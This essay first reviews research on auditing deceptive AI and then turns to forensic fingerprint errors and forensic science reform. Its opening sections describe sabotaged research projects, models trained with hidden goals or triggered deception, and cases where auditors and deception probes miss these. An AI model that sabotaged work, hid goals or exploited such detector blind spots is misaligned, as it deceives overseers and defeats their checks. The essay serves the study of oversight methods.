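Measuring an error rate takes many auditors and many cases, as in the large studies of fingerprint examiners. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that scale than the auditing games did. A human researcher stood in for a deceptive AI and produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged versions of research projects. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, help from AI, and the option of running their own experiments.

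The human auditors reached an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have been guessing. At one threshold they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flags at that threshold would be right. At a lower threshold the auditors caught 82% of the sabotaged projects but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest ones. The best AI auditor reached an AUROC of 0.74, though its lead over the humans could be due to chance. On an earlier 2026 benchmark of sabotaged research code, AI-assisted human auditors reached 0.68.

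Unlike most reviewers, the auditors learned the right answer after each audit. But their experience in AI safety research varied, and Shenoy and colleagues think more experienced people might do much better.

Auditors who found one problem could still miss the rest. The projects contained 33 acts of sabotage. On average, an auditor fully identified about one in six of those present, and 16 of the 33 went completely undetected. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major act of sabotage, but none of the five found the other two.

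Automated auditors can take part in far more trials. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or failed to interpret, much as Anthropic's agent lost its evidence in the final report.

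The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and every model had something to find, so these figures don't measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how common they might be, because its auditor examined an ordinary model with no implanted behaviour. With two of the prompts given to the model, the auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only about half the time (49% and 53%). When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor rarely reached that conclusion. In most of its mistakes, the auditor reported a vague, benign-sounding goal that could apply to almost any model.

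### Detectors need testing too

To build a probe of a model's internal activity, researchers have to choose examples of deception, decide what score counts as suspicious, and check that the probe still works on new material. A mistake at any step can make the probe as misleading as a badly calibrated human judge.

The auditors in the British game had a probe that pointed strongly to Cedar across many tasks, but they did not trust it enough to rely on it. They had some reason for caution, because the probe also reacted to double negatives, a harmless habit that the red team had given to Baobab and Oak. It also made Maple look suspicious because the auditors had set its normal range using too few ordinary conversations, a false signal that disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The auditors also told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose. It did not rise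 for Oak, so they rightly ignored the probe's results for that model.

A calibration error can inflate published accuracy figures. In a well-known 2025 experiment, a probe appeared to catch at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of lies.

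It is also harder to establish that a model lied than that its answer was wrong. If training has led a model to believe a falsehood, or merely to repeat it, there may be no lie for a probe to detect. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they knew the truth.

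The researchers reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. When models lied because they were instructed to, two kinds of probe and a test based on answer probabilities typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, the same methods scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Another AI that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

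The capability of the model being examined also matters. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise arguments that models wrote when told to defend wrong answers. The best probes were over 90% accurate, but probes on the smallest models did no better than chance. Cooney and colleagues likewise found that detectors did better on more capable models, at least when the models were instructed to lie.

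More varied training data seems to help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents carrying out a secret task alongside their official one. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of simulated tasks, slightly ahead of the best AI monitors that read the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). They also did well on most of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. The median AUROC across the eight was 0.91, but one model's was only 0.63.

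One of the eight models promoted a fictional company's services to business customers and behaved normally with everyone else. In both settings it denied having a hidden goal. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of these denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. With other users it caught 2%, no more than its false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have represented itself as having the goal in that setting. An auditor who tested the model only as an ordinary user would therefore have seen no sign of deception from the probe.

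A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed to review mostly honest output. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for outright falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. If those rates applied to 10,000 outputs, 1% of them deceptive, 22% of the flags would be correct at the 2% setting and 16% at the 1% setting. Long tasks could make this worse, because each turn of an honest run is another chance for a false alarm.

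A simpler detection method is to ask the model how likely its own answer is to be true. *Confidently Deceptive* tests this on models whose weights are public, using another AI to judge which answers were deceptive. Low reported belief identified deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the instructions asked for a false answer, and up to 0.89 when the model deceived without such an instruction. The signal was weaker in some models trained to answer falsely whenever a particular cue appeared. Those models reported high belief in their false answers, so an auditor who relied on the test would have accepted those answers.

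## The Mayfield fingerprint error and the bias of a second opinion

The usual safeguard against one person's mistaken inspection is to ask a second person. The FBI required a second examiner to verify every fingerprint identification, yet in 2004 three of its examiners and an outside expert wrongly identified a fingerprint as Brandon Mayfield's. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs how this happened.

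### From Madrid to Portland

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked the FBI, through Interpol, to help identify them. An FBI examiner marked seven features on one of the prints and searched a database covering more than 47 million people. The search produced 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, whose prints were on file from a teenage arrest and from military service.

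On 19 March, the examiner concluded that Mayfield had left the print. A second examiner, a retired FBI specialist working on contract, verified the identification, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings.

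On 13 April, the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, the FBI laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" in the identification, without having asked the Spanish for their reasons. The unit chief flew to Madrid to explain the identification, and the Spanish agreed to re-examine the prints. The FBI's later account of this meeting was so ambiguous that a judge apparently thought the Spanish had accepted the match. When journalists began asking about an American suspect, the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee, and on 6 May it arrested him as a material witness.

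The court appointed an independent expert, Kenneth Moses, who agreed with the FBI on 19 May. That same day, the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and on 24 May the FBI withdrew its identification.

### How the examiners came to see a match

Part of the resemblance was real. Examiners compare the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and the first examiner listed 15 such features shared by the Madrid print and Mayfield's finger. The positions of ten of them also matched Daoud's finger. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how often two people's prints agree this closely, but the published anecdotes described no more than eight or nine matching features.

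Database searches make such coincidences more likely. The software searches millions of prints for the most similar ones, so if the true source's prints are missing, as Daoud's were, it returns the wrong people's prints that are hardest to tell apart from his. One expert with 14 years on a certification board recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one involving a candidate from a computer search. Graders of a language model trained on human approval face a similar problem.

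The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that the examiner found them in blurred parts of the Madrid print because he had seen them in Mayfield's. Before seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner had marked seven features for the database search. Afterward, he changed the type or position of five of them, and each change made the mark fit Mayfield's print better. Four of those five had been right the first time. He told investigators that he routinely disregarded his database marks when comparing prints, so he never had to explain why his first reading was wrong.

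The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and the edges of ridges. The unit chief found one pair of dots "very persuasive", although it appeared in only one of several prints on file from the same finger. None of these details matched Daoud's print. The examiners counted the details that agreed with Mayfield's print and ignored similar details that didn't.

Under the FBI's rules, a single difference without a valid explanation ruled out an identification. The entire upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's. The examiners decided it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person, even though the ridges ran consistently across the gap. They had a plausible explanation for each of the other differences too, but the Inspector General thought they relied on too many such explanations to be certain of the match. None of this violated the laboratory's written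 standards, which were vague and only 11 pages long.

The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they identified him. By the time the Spanish objected, the examiners had learned his religion and that one of his clients was a terrorist. The Inspector General thinks this knowledge probably made them less willing to reconsider. The unit chief admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

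### What the second opinions were worth

The verifier knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. Several members of an expert panel convened by the FBI said this had "tainted" the verification. The Inspector General was more cautious, because the verifier refused to be interviewed and had left no notes, while colleagues described him as independent and careful. The unit chief said knowing the others' conclusions had biased his own review, but that review was informal and the rules did not require it.

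The Inspector General gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no colleagues at the FBI, reached the same conclusion. This suggests that office loyalty doesn't fully explain the error. But Moses also knew the expected answer, which could have biased him. He later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He also said he had never seen or read of two different people's prints sharing eight features, so the resemblance might have fooled him even if he hadn't known the FBI's view.

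There is better evidence that the FBI's verification was weak in general. The unit chief had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very cautious, but the verifiers may also have caught few of their errors.

Suppose each examiner wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of prints from different people. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one pair in a million. If the second always followed the first, both would be wrong about one in 1,000, and each false match would appear to have the support of two examiners. Hiding the first examiner's answer from the second makes their errors more independent, but not completely, because both still examine the same confusing prints.

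### Five examiners and their own old cases

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield case to test whether background information can change an expert's verdict. They recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each examiner, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

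The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point within a year, but did not know when. A colleague gave each of them their old pair of prints and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. They could use their normal equipment and take as long as they liked, and their instructions were to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the original identification.

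Nobody retested the examiners without the misleading story, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a later study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing, four or more would change in only about one in 2,000 such experiments. Even with a 30% chance, four or more would change only 3% of the time, so the story probably affected their verdicts.

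The size of the effect is much less certain. Four out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to 99%, and the examiners were volunteers whose old files the researchers could obtain, not a random sample. For an examiner who believed it, the story was also unusually strong evidence that the prints came from different people. A rumour about a suspect would be much weaker evidence. Despite the paper's title, the story pushed examiners towards rejecting true matches, the opposite of the error in the Mayfield case.

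Dror and colleagues reply that, because they ran the test under real working conditions, even one susceptible examiner in five would be serious. They add that if they had tested ten times as many people and nobody else had changed their mind, roughly a tenth of the sample would still have been affected. This is a fair defence of the claim that experts can be swayed, but a laboratory cannot use it to estimate how many of its ordinary cases are at risk.

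### How the same evidence can produce a different verdict

In the Mayfield case, the suspect's print changed what the examiner thought he saw. Case information can also change a verdict without changing what an examiner sees, by lowering how much similarity the examiner requires to declare a match.

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, models the perceived similarity of two prints with two overlapping bell curves, one for pairs from the same source and one for pairs from different sources. An examiner declares an identification above one threshold, an exclusion below another, and an inconclusive result in between. Thompson fitted the curves to the results of a large test of fingerprint examiners. The average for same-source pairs was 3.52 standard deviations above the average for different-source pairs, and the threshold for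 an identification was 2.97 standard deviations above it.

At that threshold, an identification is about 500 times as likely when the prints share a source as when they do not. The ratio falls to about 250 at a threshold of 2.75 and to about 39 at a threshold of 2. Compared with the original threshold, a threshold of 2 yields about a third more true identifications but about 15 times as many false ones.

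Thompson then put these examiners into a simple imaginary legal system. Each suspect is also shown to an eyewitness, and eyewitnesses identify 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner's result is inconclusive, the court convicts half the time. The threshold for an exclusion falls along with the threshold for an identification.

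| Threshold for an identification | Guilty suspects convicted | Innocent suspects convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 62.4% | 1.6% |
| 2.50 | 69.6% | 3.5% |
| 2.00 | 74.4% | 6.3% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate real conviction rates. They show why a small shift in an examiner's threshold can have a large effect, and examiners may not notice the shift. If they use different thresholds in real cases than in tests, their error rates will differ too.

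Some European examiners report how much more probable the observed similarity would be if the prints shared a source than if they didn't, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. This removes the threshold for declaring a match, but an examiner who has heard about a confession might still give a higher number.

### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. But if a laboratory sends only identifications for checking, the second examiner can guess from the request alone that the first found a match. An internal FBI review therefore proposed including difficult pairs that did not match in up to 10% of the blind packages. The Inspector General's assessment of the FBI Laboratory's responses recommended putting such pairs into a small percentage of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them.

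The FBI found suitable decoys difficult and time-consuming to prepare. Instead, it introduced blind verification for cases in which examiners had reached a conclusion about only one print, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The process covered identifications, exclusions and inconclusive results, so a request for verification no longer revealed the first examiner's conclusion.

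A supervisor chose the second examiner from a different team and supplied an unmarked photograph of the crime-scene print. The suspect's prints also came as photographs, because a screen image from the database would have revealed that a computer search had produced them. If the two examiners disagreed, they exchanged and discussed their analyses, and took the dispute to their superiors if they still could not agree. They had to record the disagreement in the case file, and any resulting identification needed another blind verification before the laboratory could report it. The Inspector General had preferred to start again with new examiners, because one of the original two might talk the other into agreeing.

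### Staged disclosure

Blind verification protects the second examiner from the first one's opinion, but both could still reason backwards from the suspect's print. Staged disclosure, which forensic scientists call linear sequential unmasking, controls the order in which an examiner sees information. The FBI's version works as follows:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features on a photograph, records any signs of distortion, and decides whether the print is clear enough to support an identification.
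2. Only then does the examiner look at the suspect's prints and compare them.
3. If the examiner now wants to use a feature of the crime-scene print that was not marked in the first step, it goes on a second photograph. The first photograph stays unchanged.
4. If a complex comparison leads to an identification, the examiner records an explanation for each difference attributed to distortion, together with the physical evidence for it.

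Examiners may still change their minds, but anyone reviewing the case can see what they changed and when. In the Mayfield case, a second photograph would have shown that five of the original seven marks had moved or changed type. The Inspector General's consultants thought examiners should give less weight to features they noticed late. The rules did not require this, though the training materials advised caution.

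### Evidence and cost

The evidence for both remedies is mostly indirect. The FBI used blind verification to re-examine 174 earlier identifications in which a database search had linked a suspect to a single print, as in the Mayfield case, and confirmed all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.7%. Nobody independently knew the right answers, so an error that both examiners made would have gone unnoticed. The exercise also found no mistakes, so it cannot show that blind verification catches them.

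FBI examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion in blind cases and that they now felt free to disagree. Everyone interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements. This suggests that second opinions had become more independent, but neither of the Inspector General's reviews measured whether errors fell.

The best evidence for staged disclosure is the Mayfield case itself, where an incomplete early record was more accurate than the later reading. The Inspector General saw a "strong possibility" that fuller notes would have led the examiners to notice more of the differences. But ten of the features they relied on were real, so an accurate first record would still have shown the resemblance that started the error.

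Both remedies take examiners' time. The Inspector General warned that the FBI could not introduce the fuller documentation without many more staff or fewer cases. The laboratory limited blind verification partly to avoid slowing its casework.

### The case for telling examiners more

Examiners do need some background. A print from a curved surface may look distorted, and a shoe collected six months after a crime may have worn down. Thompson accepts this and uses a distinction drawn by the National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body. Information is relevant to the task if it changes how probable the observed patterns would be, either if the marks share a source or if they do not. A confession makes the suspect more likely to be guilty, but it does not change how similar the prints should look if they came from the same finger or from different ones. An examiner can therefore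 be told about the curved surface without being told about the confession.

Some psychologists doubt that withholding irrelevant information from examiners is necessary. The Open University's *CSI*, written by researchers in the field, notes that some studies of how context affects examiners had very small samples, no control group or no measure of accuracy, and that a biased examiner is not necessarily wrong. A commentary that Thompson quotes suggests that irrelevant information may even make examiners more accurate.

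Thompson's own model partly supports them. He gave 1 point for each correct verdict and deducted 1 point for acquitting a guilty suspect and 10 for convicting an innocent one. When 90% of suspects were guilty, lowering the identification threshold from 3 to 1.75 raised the system's score from 31 to 49. When only 10% were guilty, the same change lowered the score from 77 to 15. An examiner who knew how strong the other evidence was could in principle adjust the threshold accordingly.

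Thompson replies that examiners usually hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. Jurors may also count the same evidence twice. If an eyewitness's statement persuades an examiner to declare a match, the jury hears a witness and a fingerprint expert who seem to agree independently. Lower thresholds put innocent people at greater risk even where they improve the overall score. In the model, an innocent suspect's chance of conviction rises from 1.6% to 8.1% when the threshold falls from 3 to 1.75. Thompson thinks examiners who adjust their thresholds to the case should at least disclose it, but they can only disclose adjustments they know they have made.

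## What the national reviews of forensic science demanded

Blind verification and staged disclosure make examiners more independent, but a laboratory can adopt both without learning how often its examiners are wrong. In 2009 and 2016, two panels of American scientists concluded that most forensic disciplines that compare patterns by eye had never properly measured their examiners' error rates.

DNA testing had made the gap hard to ignore, because it could show years later that a hair or bloodstain came from someone other than the person in prison. By 2016, it had led to 342 exonerations, according to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House. In many of those cases, experts had wrongly told juries that similar hairs, bullets, bite marks or shoe prints implicated the defendant with high certainty.

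DNA analysis had also needed improvement. A New York court rejected it in 1989, when laboratories still had no tested and consistent rules for declaring a match. Scientists from inside and outside forensics then developed reliable rules.

### The 2009 report

Congress ordered the earlier review, the National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). Its committee concluded that research had rigorously shown only nuclear DNA analysis to be able to consistently connect evidence to a particular person or object. The committee did not assess each discipline in detail, and it did not call the others worthless. Examining a hair under a microscope, for example, may reliably reveal some characteristics of the person it came from, even if it can't identify that person.

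The committee's main complaint was that most disciplines that relied on an examiner's judgment lacked research establishing how accurate that judgment was, or how much an examiner's expectations affected it. It cited the experiment in which Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners their own old cases. The committee saw no good evidence that the profession had done enough about bias.

It also compared forensic science with medicine. A doctor can usually follow a patient's progress and learn whether a diagnosis was right, and mammography programmes routinely give doctors this feedback. Forensic examiners would have to create their own, through compulsory tests that resemble real casework. The main recommendations were:

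- **Accuracy:** researchers should measure error on realistic cases, with a representative sample of examiners and laboratories, and distinguish the average examiner's performance from that of the individual who testifies.
- **Bias:** researchers should study how background information affects examiners, and laboratories should then adopt procedures to limit the effect.
- **Qualifications:** every laboratory should need accreditation and every examiner certification, which would include proficiency tests.
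- **Reporting:** examiners should use standard terms and state how uncertain their results are.
- **Independence:** federal money should encourage states to remove public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors.

The committee wanted Congress to create a National Institute of Forensic Science to lead this work. It rejected placing the institute in the Justice Department, because a department that prosecutes people has a conflict of interest. It also considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, but thought NIST's ties to forensic science were too limited.

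The committee also did not expect the courts to force the change. In the published opinions, trial judges rarely excluded or restricted the prosecution's experts, and appeal courts routinely upheld the judges' decisions. Judges seemed much stricter in civil cases, where both sides are more likely to have their own experts.

### Two kinds of validity

PCAST's 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, gave judges a test they could apply to a particular method. It separates two kinds of validity that people tend to conflate when they rely on an expert's reputation. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same answer again), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if a particular examiner used it reliably in the case at hand.

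DNA analysis shows why a court needs both. The chance that two people share a full DNA profile is tiny and calculable, but a laboratory can still swap two samples.

The evidence a method needs depends on how much judgment it involves. An objective method has written instructions detailed enough for a machine, or a person exercising little judgment, to carry out each step, so researchers can test the steps one at a time. In a subjective method, the examiner chooses which features to compare and decides how much similarity is enough. Because no instructions specify these steps, researchers can't test them separately. PCAST concluded that researchers must instead treat the examiner's mind as a black box by giving many examiners many independent problems with known answers and counting the errors.

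PCAST required at least two such studies, done by different groups on material like that found in casework, and preferred that they be published in peer-reviewed journals. The results apply only to the kind of material tested. If examiners make false identifications in 1 case in 50, no expert should imply greater accuracy in court.

PCAST accepted no substitute for this testing. Experience, certification, accreditation and written protocols can help people apply a valid method properly, but neither they nor agreement among practitioners can show that the method is valid.

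Software has to pass empirical tests as well. In a New York murder case, two competing programs gave different results on whether a DNA mixture contained a contribution of about 1% from the defendant. The developer of one program told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because the mathematics made it impossible to implicate someone wrongly. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) replied that the mathematics was sound but depended on assumptions about DNA profiles, and that only tests could show whether those assumptions held. The judge excluded the evidence, and the defendant was later acquitted.

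### The verdict on each discipline

PCAST examined six methods in detail and reviewed the Justice Department's case for a seventh, hair comparison. It reached these conclusions:

| Method | Evidence | Foundational validity |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Tests of every step, plus genetic databases | Yes |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Tests of software on a narrow range of samples | Yes for some software, with up to three contributors and at least 20% of the DNA from the person of interest; no for subjective interpretation |
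| Fingerprints | Two black-box studies | Yes, but with a substantial rate of false identifications |
| Firearms | One suitable black-box study | Not yet |
| Bite marks | No suitable black-box study; high error rates in the few other studies | No, and unlikely ever to have it |
| Shoe prints, when linked to one particular shoe | No suitable study | No |
| Microscopic hair comparison | No study that supports it | No |

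Bite-mark analysis did worst, which relies on the assumptions that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records those differences faithfully. In the few existing studies, examiners' false identification rates were typically above 10% and sometimes far higher. Examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. Some practitioners worried that excluding bite marks from court would hamper convictions. PCAST replied that the scientific solution was to develop a valid method, but it thought the prospects so poor that it advised against spending much money on trying.

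Even for fingerprint examiners, whose method passed its review, PCAST set further conditions for regarding testimony in a given case as valid. Examiners had to report their proficiency test results and disclose whether they had recorded the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. They also had to disclose what else they knew about the case and check that the print was similar in quality to those in the studies. PCAST wanted every laboratory to adopt the kind of staged record that the FBI introduced after the Mayfield error.

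### Objections from prosecutors and practitioners

On the day the report came out, the Justice Department raised potentially the most damaging objection to it, that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST asked for the studies. Twenty-six parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, the vast majority of which PCAST had already reviewed. In late December 2016, the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer.

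Many forensic organisations accepted that black-box studies were useful but not that they were essential. They pointed to research on how much fingerprints or hairs vary between people, and to examiners' training and experience. None proposed another way to find out how often examiners are right. A committee that covers hair comparison acknowledged that nobody knew the method's error rate, but said that this did not make the discipline "any less scientific". PCAST considered the missing error rate the central problem. Variation between people shows only that a reliable method might be possible, since an examiner may still fail to see the difference between two hairs that differ.

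Fingerprint specialists compared their work with medicine, where doctors often act on experience without firm evidence. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for their benefit, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. That is a good argument about what courts should admit, but the scientific comparison still largely holds, because a doctor's untested judgment may be unreliable too.

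The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the country's largest organisation of prosecutors, also argued in a letter to President Obama that forensic methods include technical and specialised knowledge as well as science, and so need not meet a scientific standard of validity. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, replies that the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* requires judges to check the reliability of all expert testimony, whatever its label. The prosecutors had some legal basis for their argument, because the same decision gives judges considerable freedom in how they check reliability, but calling a comparison technical does not make it more accurate.

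Laboratory directors wanted practitioners to help design and run the studies. PCAST had recommended that third parties with no stake in the outcome run them, or at least take part. The two positions are compatible if practitioners help choose realistic material and outsiders control the answers and the scoring.

The fingerprint specialists argued more persuasively that research budgets were small, so counting only black-box studies could leave too little money for research on how examiners reach their decisions and on replacing judgment with measurement. PCAST largely agreed for methods that black-box studies had already established, such as fingerprint analysis. It added that examiners in a discipline without such studies could stop testifying based on the subjective method and develop an objective one instead.

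Koehler is not neutral, as he had criticised forensic science since the early 1990s. He says nobody knows how accurate any forensic conclusions are, which goes further than PCAST, who thought two studies gave usable figures for fingerprints. But on the main dispute, the critics never produced the evidence that would have proved him wrong.

### Reopening the hair cases

For decades, FBI examiners used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects, and testified about the resemblance. Between 2009 and 2012, DNA tests contradicted such testimony in three cases and led to exonerations. The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with two outside organisations, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

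NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* describes the procedure. The partners first agreed on which kinds of statement an examiner could legitimately make about a hair comparison and which went too far. The FBI and the two outside organisations reviewed the material independently and had a process for settling disagreements. The Justice Department had to notify the defendants or their lawyers of the results.

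The reviewers looked for three kinds of error. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains that some examiners stated or implied that a hair could only have come from one person, and others gave the match a statistical weight that no research supported. The third error was to offer the examiner's own experience, such as the number of hairs they had compared, as proof of accuracy.

By March 2015, the FBI had reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. In 268 of them, an examiner had incriminated the defendant in trial testimony, and that testimony contained errors in 257 (96%). At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. According to NACDL's article, 26 of 27 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports, although a press release it cites gives the total as 28. Finding the transcripts was a major obstacle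 because some trials had taken place more than 30 years earlier.

The 96% is the rate at which examiners overstated their evidence, though it is often mistaken for the error rate of hair comparison. An examiner could exaggerate the strength of a match when the hair did come from the defendant, and a defendant could be guilty even if the hair was someone else's.

A 2002 FBI study gives a better idea of the method's accuracy. Researchers used mitochondrial DNA to re-examine hairs from 170 old samples. In 9 of the 80 cases (11%) where examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable, the DNA showed that they came from different people. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 5% and 20%. The test could also miss some false matches, because relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA. PCAST called the result a "stunningly high error rate", but the 11% is the share of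 matches that were wrong, so it depends on how often the police had the right suspect as well as on the examiners' accuracy.

The damage also extended beyond the FBI, which had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of state and local examiners. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, counted at least 129 people in the United States whose false convictions rested partly on hair comparison, including 15 who had been sentenced to death. By 2018, the FBI's review had grown to 484 cases with incriminating testimony, and 93% of those cases contained errors.

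Cole and colleagues also found that testimony within the review's agreed limits was just as damaging as testimony that broke them. They started from known false convictions, so they could not measure how often either kind of testimony misleads a jury. Still, their finding is a reason not to rely on careful wording. Jurors told that a hair is "consistent with" the defendant's may still treat it as a match, especially if nobody mentions how often such matches are wrong.

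The review did help some defendants. NACDL's *First Convictions Vacated as a Result of the Hair Microscopy Review Project* reports the first convictions that courts overturned because of it. In March 2016, the Justice Department announced that it would extend the review to other forensic methods, but the next administration suspended that plan in April 2017.

### What American institutions adopted

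The 2009 report led to two new bodies. One was the National Commission on Forensic Science, which was founded in 2013 and advised the Justice Department. Its *Root Cause Analysis (RCA) in Forensic Science* recommended that federal and federally funded laboratories adopt set procedures for tracing the causes of their errors. Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission's charter expire in 2017.

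The other body, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees at NIST, still exists. It develops and promotes standards for each discipline, but it can't compel laboratories to follow them. PCAST wanted statisticians and measurement scientists from outside the field to approve every standard, because committees of practitioners might otherwise codify their existing practices. NIST adopted PCAST's proposal to review the scientific foundations of individual methods, and its review of bite marks reached much the same conclusion as PCAST's.

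The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that when the hair results came out, the FBI was planning standards for testimony and reports in 19 disciplines. The Justice Department later issued rules, discipline by discipline, on what its examiners may say. Under the fingerprint rules, examiners may not claim a zero error rate or absolute certainty, or cite the number of comparisons they have made as a measure of their accuracy.

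PCAST demanded that examiners volunteer the error rates from relevant studies, but these rules do not require it. Jurors who hear no error rate may assume a very low one. In an online survey of 322 Americans eligible for jury service, Koehler found that 88% believed scientific tests provided a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods. In an earlier study, people's median estimates of the chance of an error ranged from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. PCAST's upper estimates of the rate of false identifications by fingerprint examiners, drawn from two studies, were 1 in 306 and 1 in 18.

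Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, changed on 1 December 2023. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts, so an exaggerated conclusion is no longer acceptable just because the method is sound. An official note to the amendment says that forensic experts who use subjective methods should avoid claiming absolute certainty, and that judges should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible.

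Judges could already demand most of this. Koehler argued in 2018 that the legal standard was adequate but courts were failing to apply it, often because earlier courts had admitted the same kind of evidence. The amendment makes that reliance on precedent harder to defend, but judges still have to enforce it. It binds only federal courts, and states, which try most criminal cases, set their own rules.

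### A regulator with legal powers

England and Wales went further in regulating laboratories. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 requires a public official, the Forensic Science Regulator, to write a code of practice and keep it under review. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code*, the code came into force on 2 October 2023, and its first version listed 51 forensic activities. On the same day, Home Office (2023) regulations brought in the Regulator's power to issue compliance notices to providers who break the code. The Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* took effect on 2 October 2025.

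The code does not automatically keep unaccredited work out of court. The Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences' *Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice comes into force* (2023) says that experts without the relevant accreditation must declare that they do not comply and give any mitigating factors, such as how they validated their methods and how experienced they are. Prosecutors and courts then decide how to treat the evidence. The society expected many of its members who worked for the defence to lack accreditation at first, so a strict ban could have left defendants with fewer experts to challenge the prosecution's.

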